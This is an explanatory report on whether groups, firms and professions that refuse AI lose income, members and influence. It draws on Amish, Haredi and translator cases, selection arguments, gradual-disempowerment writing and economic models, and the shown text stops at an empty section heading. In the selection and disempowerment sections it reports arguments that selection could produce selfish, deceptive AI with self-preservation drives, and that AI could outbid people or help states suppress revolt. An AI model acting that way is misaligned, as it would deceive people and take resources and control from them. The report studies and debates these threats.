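# Economic and competitive pressure on groups and institutions that refuse AI

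## What it means to refuse AI, and what a refuser could lose

Some groups, firms and professions choose not to use artificial intelligence (AI) even though they could. Their reasons may be religious, ethical, artistic or commercial, and their refusals range from a complete ban to a single rule about one kind of work. Nearly all of them trade with, compete with or live beside people who do use AI. If AI lets those people charge less, work faster or grow richer, the refusers may lose income, members and influence, possibly until they dwindle or change their minds.

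The Amish settlement in Holmes County, Ohio, has around 40,000 people. They belong to a Christian tradition that still farms with horses, and their churches restrict which technologies members may own. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells the story of Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones. When his employer, a concrete contractor, wanted to buy an excavating machine, Wengerd researched it by calling ChatGPT from a flip phone. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have web access, and that fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI (systems that produce text, images or speech on request). By his estimate, at most 2,000 of them have tried it.

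In Global Voices' interview *We think humans should be doing the actual creation work* (2025), Tina Julsgaard, who runs a translation agency in Spain, describes FairLoc, a stamp she helped create in 2024 to certify that a person made a translation. Translators who sign the FairLoc agreement may look at machine output for inspiration, but they may not correct a machine's draft, a practice called post-editing that has spread quickly through the trade. Julsgaard says her agency has seen more requests for purely human work, but also that many linguists are leaving the field because they cannot earn enough.

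The last case concerns a profession, though it begins with one conference interpreter. In *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting*, rpstranslations (2026) describes sending an overseas client an estimate for a team of interpreters. The client asked for a new estimate with AI in place of the people. The interpreter declined and advised against AI for that event. If every association of interpreters made this refusal a rule of the profession, it would bind interpreters, but the client could still take the job to a software company.

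### Refusal, delay and lack of means

In this report, a *refuser* is a group, firm or profession that could use AI and chooses not to, either entirely or in its core work. An *adopter* uses AI in its core work. A *non-adopter* is anyone who does not use a technology, whether by choice, delay or lack of means. Most statistics count non-adopters, most of whom are not refusers.

Lack of means is easier to distinguish from refusal. Sweidan and Ejercito (2022), in *Non-user*, divide non-use into voluntary and involuntary, and find three sources of the involuntary kind: people have no connection, a company or state has closed off their access, or they lack the skill. A village without broadband and a pensioner who cannot work the program are non-adopters, but not refusers. The Amish without web access are harder to classify. They have made no decision about AI, but some lack it because their churches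 made an earlier decision about the internet.

Delay is harder to distinguish from refusal, because a firm waiting for better tools looks the same as one that has refused them. Asking the firm what would change its mind is unreliable, because people are poor judges of how committed they are to refusing. *Why study technology non-use?*, by Baumer, Ames and colleagues, describes work by Rivka Ribak and Michele Rosenthal on people who rejected smartphones but still expected to own one eventually. Other people become refusers only after going without. *The (other) two percent also matter*, based on 25 interviews with people who refused mobile phones, separates "ideologists", who had a worked-out objection, from "realizers", who went without a phone because they had to and found that they liked it.

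An Italian survey shows how much it matters to separate refusers from other non-users. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 adults, of whom 373 had not used an AI chatbot in the past year. Of these, 151 did not know about chatbots or could not use them, while the other 222 stayed away by preference or because they saw no use for them. Only 31.9% of the 222, about 70 people, said they had no interest in ever using one. Counting all non-users as firm refusers would therefore have overstated their number about fivefold, and some of the 70 may simply have been indifferent. The respondents chose to take part, and nearly 70% had degrees, compared with about 15% of Italians, so these shares should not be treated as national figures.

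Refusal can also be full or partial. Yarn Spinner, which makes software for game developers, is close to a total refuser. In *Why We Don't Use AI*, posted in January 2026, the firm says it puts no generative AI in its product, writes its code without AI tools and rejects outside contributions that it knows contain AI-generated material. Lack of expertise doesn't explain this refusal, since the same people once wrote books on machine learning. FairLoc's signatories refuse only partially, keeping AI out of the draft but allowing it at the edge of the screen.

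Religious leaders and economists may define a community's core work differently. Leaders of the Haredi Jews, the strictly Orthodox communities in which many men study religious texts well into adulthood, met in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026 to plan a campaign against AI. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that they thought it close to blasphemous to let a machine expound the Torah. An economist would look first at the online trade that supports these households, and the leaders were much less strict about AI there. Refusing AI directly affects the prices of FairLoc's translators because they refuse it in the work they sell, whereas a religious school that keeps AI out of study does not sell that study.

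Some people who use AI do so reluctantly. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace (2026)* found that employers and clients have very mixed views of AI, but that when an employer wants to use it and the artist does not, the artist feels pressure to comply and sometimes has no choice. Statistics count the artists who give in as adopters, even though they wanted to refuse.

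### Income, members and influence

Income is the easiest of the three possible losses to measure. The measures are sales and profit for a firm, fees and hours for a profession, and household earnings and wealth for a community. Figures for a whole trade can mislead, however, because they don't isolate the effect of refusing AI. Global Voices cites a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' body, in which 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said they had lost income. Those figures cover translators in general, including those who post-edit machine translations. The cost of refusing is the difference between a refuser's earnings and those of a similar translator who took post-editing jobs, which pay less than translation used to. The refuser could earn much less, slightly less, or even more.

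A firm's members are its staff, and a profession's members are its practitioners. For a profession, the key measure is how many people enter and how many leave. A community gains members by birth and conversion and loses them by death and departure, so its key measure is retention, the share of children raised in the community who stay in it as adults.

Influence has no natural unit, so how to measure it depends on the group. A community's influence can be judged by its votes and elected seats, a profession's by whether its own members still write the standards and clients still ask its advice, and a firm's by whether others copy its methods. A group can also lose influence while its income holds steady. Some of the artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender (2026)*, a study of queer artists who resist generative AI, took their art off searchable platforms. They gained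 some control over its use but presumably lost part of their audience.

Each of these losses can be relative or absolute. A group suffers a *relative loss* when its share of income, people or influence falls, even if it has as much as before or more. It suffers an *absolute loss* when it has less than before.

In a hypothetical valley of 1,000 households, 200 refuse AI and together earn 10 million dollars a year, while the other 800 use it and together earn 40 million. Ten years later, with prices unchanged, the adopters earn 88 million and the refusers 12 million. The refusers' income has grown by a fifth, but their share of the valley's income has fallen from 20% to 12%, so their loss is relative but not absolute. If their income had instead fallen to 8 million, the loss would have been both.

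If 80 refusing households have also joined the adopters in this worse version, the remaining 120 share 8 million dollars, or about 67,000 each, up from 50,000. The group has lost income and members in absolute terms, but every family still in it may be better off than before. Anyone who asks whether the refusers are "doing worse" therefore has to say whether they mean the group or the people left in it.

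*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. It argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, and that those who resist the pressure to replace people with AI will eventually lose their place to those who do not. In the milder version of its scenario, people stay wealthy while their share of economic power shrinks. In the harsher one, they struggle to meet basic needs, partly because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The same could happen in the valley, where it was generous to assume unchanged prices. If adopters bid for farmland with 88 million dollars of income, the refusers' 12 million may buy less of it than their 10 million once did.

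### What can become of a refuser

A refuser may shrink as clients, recruits or children drift away, or it may give in. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear their rabbis denounce the internet. Ayala Fader, who has written a book on technology in these communities, told Keene that the rabbis first wanted a total ban, soon saw that this was impossible, and settled for filters. The communities have since come to depend economically on online commerce, and Haredi leaders now concede that AI will unavoidably be part of it.

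A group can sometimes protect itself by giving up its refusal. The Haredim gave up their ban on the internet by allowing a filtered version, and gained a livelihood that suits them. The question "Will refusers be outcompeted?" therefore combines two separate questions, whether the group will decline and whether its refusal will weaken.

There is also a middle ground between refusing a technology and adopting it. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems describes Daniel, an Amish furniture maker who used neither internet nor email. His customers, mostly outsiders, gradually moved their ordering online, which put the business at risk. He found a service that turns emails into faxes and back. It is slow and clumsy, but it let him keep his customers without using the internet or email himself.

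A third possibility is that refusers survive in a niche. Julsgaard expects human translation to last in marketing and other prominent text, where clients care about their reputation, and to lose ground in formulaic policies and legal documents. A niche may suit the people in it very well but employ far fewer of them than the trade once did.

The law may also help a refuser survive. If a statute required a human interpreter in every courtroom, court interpreters would keep their fees however cheap AI interpreting became. Somebody else, usually the public, would pay for this, and the arrangement would last only as long as the interpreters or their allies had the influence to defend it.

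Finally, the refuser may win others over. Julsgaard, for example, hopes the FairLoc stamp will help turn the whole sector back towards human-led work. Every colleague can undercut a translator who refuses alone, but if all translators refused, only outsiders could undercut them.

### A firm, a profession, a community

A firm that refuses AI still has to pay wages and rent every month. If AI lets rivals sell at prices below the firm's costs, it needs customers who will pay extra or owners who will accept lower returns. Without either, it goes bankrupt, perhaps within a year or two. The bankruptcy leaves a record, although many firms fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

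A profession cannot go bankrupt, but it fails when clients stop using its members, as the interpreter's client could have done, even if those members all work to a high standard. People within the profession can also undermine its refusal. Julsgaard says that some agencies already sell "human" translation but use machines, which is why FairLoc has a binding contract, a channel for whistleblowers and a public blacklist. A profession's refusal has little effect unless it can both police its own members and prevent clients from bypassing them, and preventing that usually takes a law.

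A community that raises its own members depends much less on customers. It needs enough income to bring up children and must give them reasons to stay. Its income may fall behind its neighbours' for generations while its population grows, which no firm could sustain. It is still exposed to competition wherever it trades, as Daniel was, and the young may leave if the gap in living standards becomes wide enough, but its decline would take generations.

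### Why the evidence is indirect

That difference in pace is one reason nobody can look up the answer yet. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, which is long enough ago for a firm to have failed but too recent for any community to have raised a generation of children while refusing generative AI.

The evidence on what refusers could lose is of several kinds, each somewhat indirect. Economic models and theoretical arguments about competition show what would happen under certain assumptions. Historical cases have known outcomes but involved different machines. Communities that restrict technology have long records of income and membership, mostly from the age of the car and the telephone. Business statistics do cover AI, but they don't separate businesses that refuse it from those that are slow to adopt it or poorly equipped to use it. Experiments can isolate the effect of working without AI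 on a given task, usually over a short time. Reports of present-day refusals concern the right people, but they are few, recent and often written by the refusers.

Deliberate refusers are also hard to find. Sweidan and Ejercito point out that researchers cannot observe non-use as they observe use, because a program records who logs in but not who never does. Surveys that ask about reasons turn up small numbers. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists (2025)*, which covered scientists who write code, sorted their ethical reasons for not adopting AI and counted 25 mentions of the environment, 24 of the conduct of AI companies and similar concerns, and five of professional standards. One of the environmental objectors wrote, "I will only use AI tools if I am desperate", which still allows for some use. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative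 AI in the Workplace* notes that the strongest critics are unlikely to volunteer for a study of AI use, so they may never answer at all. A refuser that gives in is then counted as an adopter, so a survey taken afterwards will mostly find the refusers who could afford to keep refusing.

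## The selection argument: why refusers might be displaced

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares a business that keeps relying on human labour to a modern clothing company that insists on manual looms. Companies with industrial looms would easily outcompete it, and Hendrycks expects businesses that hand more of their work to AI to outcompete the others in the same way. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a popular version of the argument, says companies that resist "don't stand a chance".

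Nobody has to plan this result. Customers buy the cheaper shirt, the hand-weaving company shrinks or buys industrial looms, and the trade ends up with fewer hand weavers. This is *selection*, in which a population changes because some of its members grow, survive or attract imitators more than others. But the loom comparison makes the conclusion look more certain than it is. The company in it weaves by hand long after industrial looms took over, so the comparison doesn't show how long the original hand-loom weavers lasted.

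### What selection needs

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ, each generation must resemble the one before, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to firms. Firms differ in how much they use AI, and each firm mostly stays the same from one year to the next. If the heavy users grow faster or attract more imitators, the economy will gradually fill up with them. Hendrycks says that once the conditions hold, the open question is how intense the pressure will be.

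His history of web browsers shows that selection can end a practice without ending the firm behind it. Microsoft protected its browser, Internet Explorer, by making some websites depend on it and preventing users from removing it. Users left anyway once it became slow and failed to display pages properly. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022 but survived by copying its rival. Its new browser, Edge, shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. A refuser can also give in and survive, as the Haredim did with the internet.

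Hendrycks then argues that selection will produce selfish and deceptive AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reject that step in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, so AI systems need not develop the drives for self-preservation and dominance typical of evolved creatures. Their criticism barely affects his argument about refusers. A forum post, also titled *The Selfish Machine*, even agrees with Hendrycks that the market eliminates weaker AI systems and that the companies with the best ones will win. But those claims concern companies that build AI. A bakery that refuses AI does not compete with them, and whether it loses customers depends on how much AI helps other bakeries.

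Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks offers only a verbal argument, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. This objection matters more for refusers, because without a model it is hard to tell whether competitive pressure would drive people out of a trade in five years or two centuries.

### The pressure on firms, cultures and states

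Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of where the pressure to use AI would come from. They note that economies, cultures and states have always needed people. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century, so most people have money to spend and firms have reason to make what people want. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI ends this dependence, firms and governments will have less reason to serve people. Decision-makers might regret that outcome and still contribute to it, because their rivals will use AI regardless.

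A firm that keeps people in charge of investments and supplies will eventually decide more slowly and less well than a firm that leaves such decisions to AI. A human expert also takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms that employ people must pay minimum wages and social contributions, and those that use AI have few equivalent costs. People and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Students may therefore avoid a profession that refuses AI while its fees are still good, which could hurt the profession before it loses any clients.

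*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that the pressure reinforces itself. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. An illustrator who refuses AI would therefore compete at first mainly with illustrators who use it. Those rivals can cut their prices only so far because they have to pay for food and rent, which an autonomous system would not.

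In culture, a refuser can lose ground even if no competitor undersells it. As more conversation, entertainment and news passes through AI systems, people who avoid those systems miss more of it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the law, which most people can deal with only through a lawyer. Some parts of culture might become as hard to take part in without AI. A community that stays out would first lose influence, and later perhaps the children who want to join in.

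They also use an older idea from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, that selection acts on whole communities. Customs that badly weakened a community tended to disappear when that community failed in competition with others. If refusing AI weakens a community, the refusal may disappear with the community. But customs can also make a group stronger. Hendrycks quotes Darwin's remark that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes, and a shared refusal might bind a community together in a similar way. Hendrycks adds the condition that a group must do better than some of its members would by breaking away. A refusing community could meet this condition without being richer, because families who value its way of life may stay even if they earn considerably less.

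States face military as well as economic pressure. Hendrycks imagines leaders who believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that holding back means certain defeat because the enemy will not hold back. Such leaders may well accept the risk. Kulveit and colleagues cite Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition limits what societies can choose in the long run, even though each is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. They also cite Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 listed the slow evolutionary erosion of humanity's core values as a risk to its future. A country might therefore be able to refuse AI for decades but not permanently. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep their citizens in charge, the states whose people had the least say might end up with the strongest economies.

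Pressure in one of these systems also spreads to the others. If a parliament protects human translators by law, firms that profit from machine translation can spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising against that law. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts from culture instead, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. A change in values weakens regulation, weaker regulation speeds up AI adoption, and adoption changes values further.

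*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* argues that a falling need for people weakens all three systems at once, so relying on the state to restrain the market, or on voters to restrain the state, only adds strain to a system that is already weakened. This argument has less force for a small group of refusers than for humanity as a whole. Translators who lose income to AI can still seek help from the state, because most states still depend on human officials and human votes.

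### Losing share without losing income

Kulveit and colleagues apply their distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment to culture and government as well as income. Under relative disempowerment, elections would continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the laws. Their cultural example is the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media have spread cultural knowledge, and ties between tribes have grown stronger, but these cultures are still marginal within the states around them.

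The example shows that a culture can flourish with little influence over its surroundings, but it is weaker evidence about refusing a technology. Indigenous peoples lost their influence through conquest and the loss of their land, not because they turned down a technology, and part of their recent flourishing came from adopting new tools.

Relative loss of income is easier to calculate. If a group of refusers has a share *s* of total income, its odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), which is its income divided by everyone else's. Every year the odds change by the factor

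(1 + *g*_refuser) / (1 + *g*_adopter),

where the two *g*'s are the yearly growth rates of the refusers' and the adopters' incomes.

If a group that refuses AI starts with 10% of all income, the ratio of its income to the adopters' is 1 to 9, or about 0.111. If its income grows at 1% a year and the adopters' at 5%, that ratio is multiplied each year by 1.01/1.05, or about 0.962. After 50 years the ratio is about 0.016, and the group's share of all income is about 1.6%. Its own income has risen by about 64%, while the adopters' income has grown to more than 11 times its starting level. If prices have not changed, the refusers are richer than they were, even though their share of all income is much smaller.

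Higher land prices could still leave refusers worse off in absolute terms, as in the valley of 1,000 households. If the supply of land is fixed and everyone keeps spending the same fraction of income on it, its price will rise in proportion to total income, here about 10.5-fold, and the refusers' income will buy less than a sixth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues describe another route to absolute loss, in which producers stop making goods for buyers whose share of spending has become too small. A refuser might find that nobody sells AI-free software or repairs older machines any more.

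Whether a group's influence falls with its income depends on the source of that influence. If a group influences politics through donations, its weight would fall from 10% towards 1.6%. If it does so through votes, it would lose no influence as long as it kept its members and votes still decided policy.

### When a gap in growth leads to decline

The calculation takes the two growth rates as given. Using it to predict what happens to refusers requires several assumptions. The adopters' advantage must last and must make them grow faster. The two groups must be in contact, whether through markets, land, politics or their children. There must also be no law or niche that shelters the refusers, and no agreement among the competitors to hold back.

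**A lasting advantage.** If the gap between the 5% and 1% growth rates closes after ten years, the refusers' share stops falling at 7%. There is some reason to expect such gaps to close between adopters, because they can all buy the same tools, but this does not help a refuser. Adopters competing with one another pass their savings on to customers, and the refuser has to compete with those lower prices for as long as AI stays cheap. Hendrycks expects the advantage to widen, since AI systems that reach human level at a task, such as playing Go, have tended to overtake people soon afterwards. But being better at a task does not always win customers, because some buyers will pay to have the work done by a person.

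**Contact.** A community that grew its own food and sold nothing would be unaffected by the price of furniture made with AI. Few groups are that isolated, and even this one would need land, would probably owe taxes in money and would raise children who could see how the neighbours lived. Economic models can address how well a no-AI zone could preserve its income by trading mainly with itself. Whatever its effect on income, isolation also reduces a group's influence over everyone outside.

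*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical blog post, questions how strong the selection pressure is and argues that Kulveit and colleagues are too abstract to settle this. The pressure might be weak because greater efficiency doesn't always lead to faster growth. A more efficient firm may pay its profits to its owners instead of expanding, customers may stay with a supplier out of habit, and a family business may accept a lower return for decades. If adopters grow at 2% a year instead of 5%, refusers growing at 1% still have 6.4% of all income after 50 years, four times as much as in the first calculation. Measured losses among firms without AI could show which growth gap is more realistic.

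A community's population may not depend on its income at all. Suppose a refusing community starts with 1% of the population and grows at 3% a year, because it has large families and keeps most of its children, while everyone else grows at 0.5%. The same formula gives it about 3.3% of the population after 50 years. If its income per head stayed constant, its total income would also grow at 3%, which is less than the adopters' 5%. Its share of income would shrink while its share of the population, and possibly of the votes, grew.

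The critic then tries to build the strongest case for the opposing side by imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds more that adapt their systems for customers. People with doubts about AI use less of it and found fewer AI companies, so they control a shrinking share of resources. Those who do take part want to feel that they are acting sensibly, so their opinions gradually change to match what they do, and the cautious lose members as well. This can happen without bankruptcies, so it is more plausible for communities and professions than the story about looms.

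In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI will be adopted in much the same way everywhere, although laws and institutions differ widely. The European Union has stronger traditions of market regulation and employment protection than the United States. A profession could therefore keep its work in one country for decades after losing it in another. He also points out that political decisions can settle technical contests for a long time, as the British Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of railway tracks.

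Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the more people stand to gain by getting around it, and it protects less if other countries do not adopt it too. This reasoning is strongest where the protected work is expensive. A law requiring human labour throughout manufacturing would raise the price of nearly everything, and voters would notice. Few people would gain much by repealing a law that required human interpreters in court, because interpreters' fees are a small part of what a court system costs.

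The selection argument assumes that competitors do not agree on restraint, though Hendrycks himself thinks they could. He cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and asks companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure he describes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic, because only a few states and a fairly small number of companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and trustworthy AI could help them reach agreements. That argument is about the leaders of AI development, who could slow the whole race. Restraint is harder to maintain for a group such as an association of illustrators, which has to hold together thousands of members and whose clients can always go elsewhere.

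### Why refusers may fail to unite

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, offer a mathematical model of this difficulty. On one side is a movement that wants AI to assist people and not replace them. On the other is a movement that wants no such limit. The first is divided into *m* parts and the second into *n*, and the second has *k* times the total strength of the first. They fight one battle after another, each between a single part of either side. In the simplest version, the first movement wins any given battle with probability

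*p* = 1 / (1 + *km*/*n*).

It wins the whole conflict once it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and it is beaten once it has lost *m* more than it has won. Writing *r* for *km*/*n*, its overall chance of winning is

*q* = (1 − *r*^*m*) / (1 − *r*^(*m*+*n*)),

as long as *r* is not exactly 1.

If the other side is four times as strong but divided into ten parts, the formula gives a completely united movement a 60% chance of winning. That chance falls to 39% if the movement is divided in two, and to about one in a thousand if it is divided into five. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity always gives the best chance against a sufficiently strong opponent.

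People may still decline to unite. In the model, each member who joins a larger coalition gives something up immediately, while the benefit comes later and only if the coalition wins. A member therefore joins only if the improvement in the odds of winning, multiplied by the value they place today on the future benefit, is greater than what they give up. Accountants have little reason to support illustrators who are losing work now if they don't expect AI to affect them, or if they expect the illustrators to lose whatever anyone does. Park and Tegmark's example is the digital artists of 2022, some of whom wanted to act immediately while others thought the danger was exaggerated. Within a year, image generators had improved enough to take away many artists' income.

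Nobody can measure the strength of either movement in the way the formula requires, so the percentages only illustrate the effect of division. The point about expectations does not depend on them. If the selection argument persuades people that refusers always lose, fewer will join or support a refusal, which makes it more likely to fail. Jedlička raises the same possibility for AI in general and compares it to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail.

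In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that strengthens the trend and leave out the resistance it is likely to provoke. Workers who lose their jobs may form unions, vote for restrictions or sabotage the systems that replaced them. Many of those now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations of displaced workers. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect that AI could help a state predict and suppress it. That answer applies once the state already depends heavily on AI, and it does not explain why resistance would fail before then.

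### Income from ownership

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions the economic part of the thesis. Even if wages disappear, AI systems will not necessarily own anything. The income they generate will go to the people who own the companies and the computers, and governments can tax it.

This suggests that some refusers could protect themselves by owning shares in firms that use AI, without using it themselves. Suppose the group with 10% of all income gets half of it from such shares, and that this half grows at 5% a year like the adopters' income. After 50 years the group has about 6% of all income instead of 1.6%, and its own income has risen more than sixfold. Only refusers who already have savings can do this, and some would see it as a betrayal of their reasons for refusing. It also makes them depend more on the state that enforces their property rights, and those who live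 entirely on dividends would have no wages to fall back on if they lost their shares.

Wealth also does not guarantee that a group keeps its position. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Commentators disagree widely about how likely gradual disempowerment is. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls it the baseline scenario even if AI systems do what their users and developers want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that a world in which AI is under control and all humans lose power anyway is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few people. This disagreement matters less for refusers than it seems, because if a few owners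 end up with most of the power, nearly everyone else loses influence, including most of the people who adopted AI to avoid falling behind.

A loss of influence may also be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining their influence, and notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Refusers have an advantage here, because a firm or profession that keeps its human skills can usually start using AI later, but may be unable to go back once those skills disappear. But a community that sells its farms in lean years may never be able to afford to buy them back.

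## Economic models: can a group without AI keep its income?

The selection argument starts from given growth rates for refusers and adopters. Economic models help explain why those rates differ and how large the difference can become. The models deal mainly with income, and in them a refuser's loss depends on what it buys and sells. A firm that competes with adopters for the same customers can lose income in absolute terms within a few years. A group that produces most of what it uses may become poorer only relative to adopters, provided it has the land and skills to go on as before.

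### The technology treadmill

In the 1950s the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane developed a theory, which he called the technology treadmill, to explain why American farmers kept adopting technology that ended up lowering their incomes. *An Essay on Farm Income* (Levins, 2001), which Cochrane helped to prepare, describes how it works. The first farmers to use a new technology have lower costs than their neighbours and are too few to affect the price of the crop, so they earn more. Other farmers follow, the total harvest grows and the price falls. The average farmer then has to adopt the technology just to keep the income he already had, and some farmers give up altogether.

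A single farmer cannot stop the treadmill by refusing new technology. CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005), from a Canadian institute for farm policy, explains that each farmer takes the price as given, so lower costs or higher yields always raise that farmer's own return. A farmer who refuses gives up that gain and still has to sell at the lower price caused by everyone else's harvests.

The same thing can happen to a firm that refuses AI. Suppose a standard translation costs 100 dollars to produce without AI, including ordinary pay for the translator, and 80 dollars with it. If the market price starts at 100 dollars, the first firm to adopt AI makes an extra 20 dollars on each job. Other firms then adopt it too, and adopters cut their prices to win more work. At a price of 90 dollars, adopters make an extra 10 dollars per job, but a firm without AI loses 10. The price keeps falling towards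 80 dollars, because at any higher price an adopter can profit by undercutting the rest. At 80 dollars, adopters make no more per job than they did before AI, clients get the whole saving, and a firm without AI that charges the market price loses 20 dollars on every job.

The refuser can stay in business if enough clients will pay 100 dollars for a human translation when they could have the other kind for 80. The extra price that buyers pay because a person did the work, the *human-made premium*, must be at least as large as the *cost gap* between producing without AI and producing with it:

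premium ≥ cost without AI − cost with AI.

Experiments have measured the premium clients will pay for several kinds of human work, but a premium that is large enough this year may be too small the next. If cheaper AI cuts adopters' costs to 40 dollars, clients have to pay 60 dollars extra for human work. A client who is willing to pay only 20 dollars extra for a human translator will then leave, even though she values human work as much as ever.

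The number of such clients matters too. Suppose the market has 1,000 jobs a month, and the clients for 50 of them would pay the extra 20 dollars. If translators who refuse AI can handle 200 jobs a month, they will compete for those 50 and push the premium below 20 dollars, until enough of these translators have left.

A refuser can also stay in business by earning less. If 60 of the 100 dollars are the translator's own pay, she can match the price of 80 dollars by cutting her pay to 40, an absolute loss of a third. A firm that cut its employees' pay by a third would probably lose them.

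Adopting does not guarantee survival either. Suppose 100 producers each make one unit, AI lets each of them make two, and the lower price raises total demand to only 120. Sixty producers are then enough, and 40 have to leave even if all of them adopt. In agriculture, demand grows little when prices fall, which is why the treadmill was so hard on farmers. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of farming, describes those who drop out as too poor, small, old or ill to adopt. Most of them lacked the means to adopt, but the price fell just as much for farmers who refused. The farmers who remained took over the land and other resources of those who left.

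The process also reduced farmers' influence, because they shrank to a few percent of the population. Weltagrarbericht adds that farmers' unions did not complain because their representatives were among those who had profited from adopting early. A professional association whose leaders have profited from AI might be just as slow to defend members who refuse it.

Levins thinks that the companies that own a technology end up with most of the gain from it. That would help refusers, because it raises adopters' costs. If a single company sold the AI that translators need, it could charge them another 15 dollars per job. Adopters' costs would then be 95 dollars instead of 80, and a refuser would need a premium of only 5 dollars. Competition between AI companies removes this protection. Levins would prefer farmers to decide together about a technology before any of them uses it. This would stop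 the treadmill if they all kept to the decision, but Park and Tegmark's model suggests they may not.

### A zone without AI

The treadmill matters less to a group whose members trade mostly with each other. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the clearest argument that such a group could keep its income. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. His paper models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power.

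In the model, people or computers can do any type of work, which Restrepo labels ω. If people supply *L*(ω) units of it, and computers devote *Q*(ω) units of computing power to it, the amount of work done is

*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω)/α(ω),

where α(ω) is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Before AGI, α is infinite, so people do everything and all income is wages. Afterwards α is finite for every type of work, though it may be very large, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. The economy has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

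According to Proposition 6 in the paper, the total wages of all workers never fall below their level before AGI. The proof uses a hypothetical *no-AI zone*, a part of the economy that produces as it did before. Suppose the average wage before AGI was $50,000, and 1% of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, moves into this zone. With constant returns, a hundredth of the workers produce a hundredth of the old output, so they still make $50,000 each on average. The rest of the economy loses what they were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals the wages they earned there.

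In this model, AGI cannot push the average wage below 50,000. If the wage were 45,000, each person who moved into the zone would add 50,000 to output there and subtract 45,000 elsewhere, raising total output. But competitive markets already arrange work so that no such move can raise output.

Restrepo uses the zone to show what happens to workers outside it, but refusers would actually live in it. If the assumptions hold, they would keep the old 50,000 and give up whatever AGI would have added to their incomes, so their loss would be relative but not absolute.

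The model also limits how far ahead other workers can get. No employer will pay more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, so wages stop rising at that level. If the ceiling is 90,000 dollars on average, a refuser earns 40,000 less than someone who works alongside AI, but the gap stops growing. Income from computing power has no ceiling, so an adopter who also owns computers that bring in 10,000 dollars a year, and whose holdings grow by 5% a year in line with the total stock, will receive about 115,000 a year from them after 50 years. In the long run nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, and an adopter who has only a wage falls almost as far behind them as a refuser does.

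The ceiling also applies to work that only people do. Restrepo distinguishes work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, from work it can do without, such as crafts, literature and hospitality. In the model, computers eventually take part in all the essential work. People may continue to do some of the non-essential work without competition from machines, but only where it pays less than it would cost to automate. A potter, for example, might face no such competition because pots earn too little to justify the cost of the computing power.

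People in a no-AI zone would still depend on one another's work, which is one advantage that income figures don't measure. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI nobody would miss them. Restrepo's title refers to this loss of a sense of being needed.

### What the zone would need

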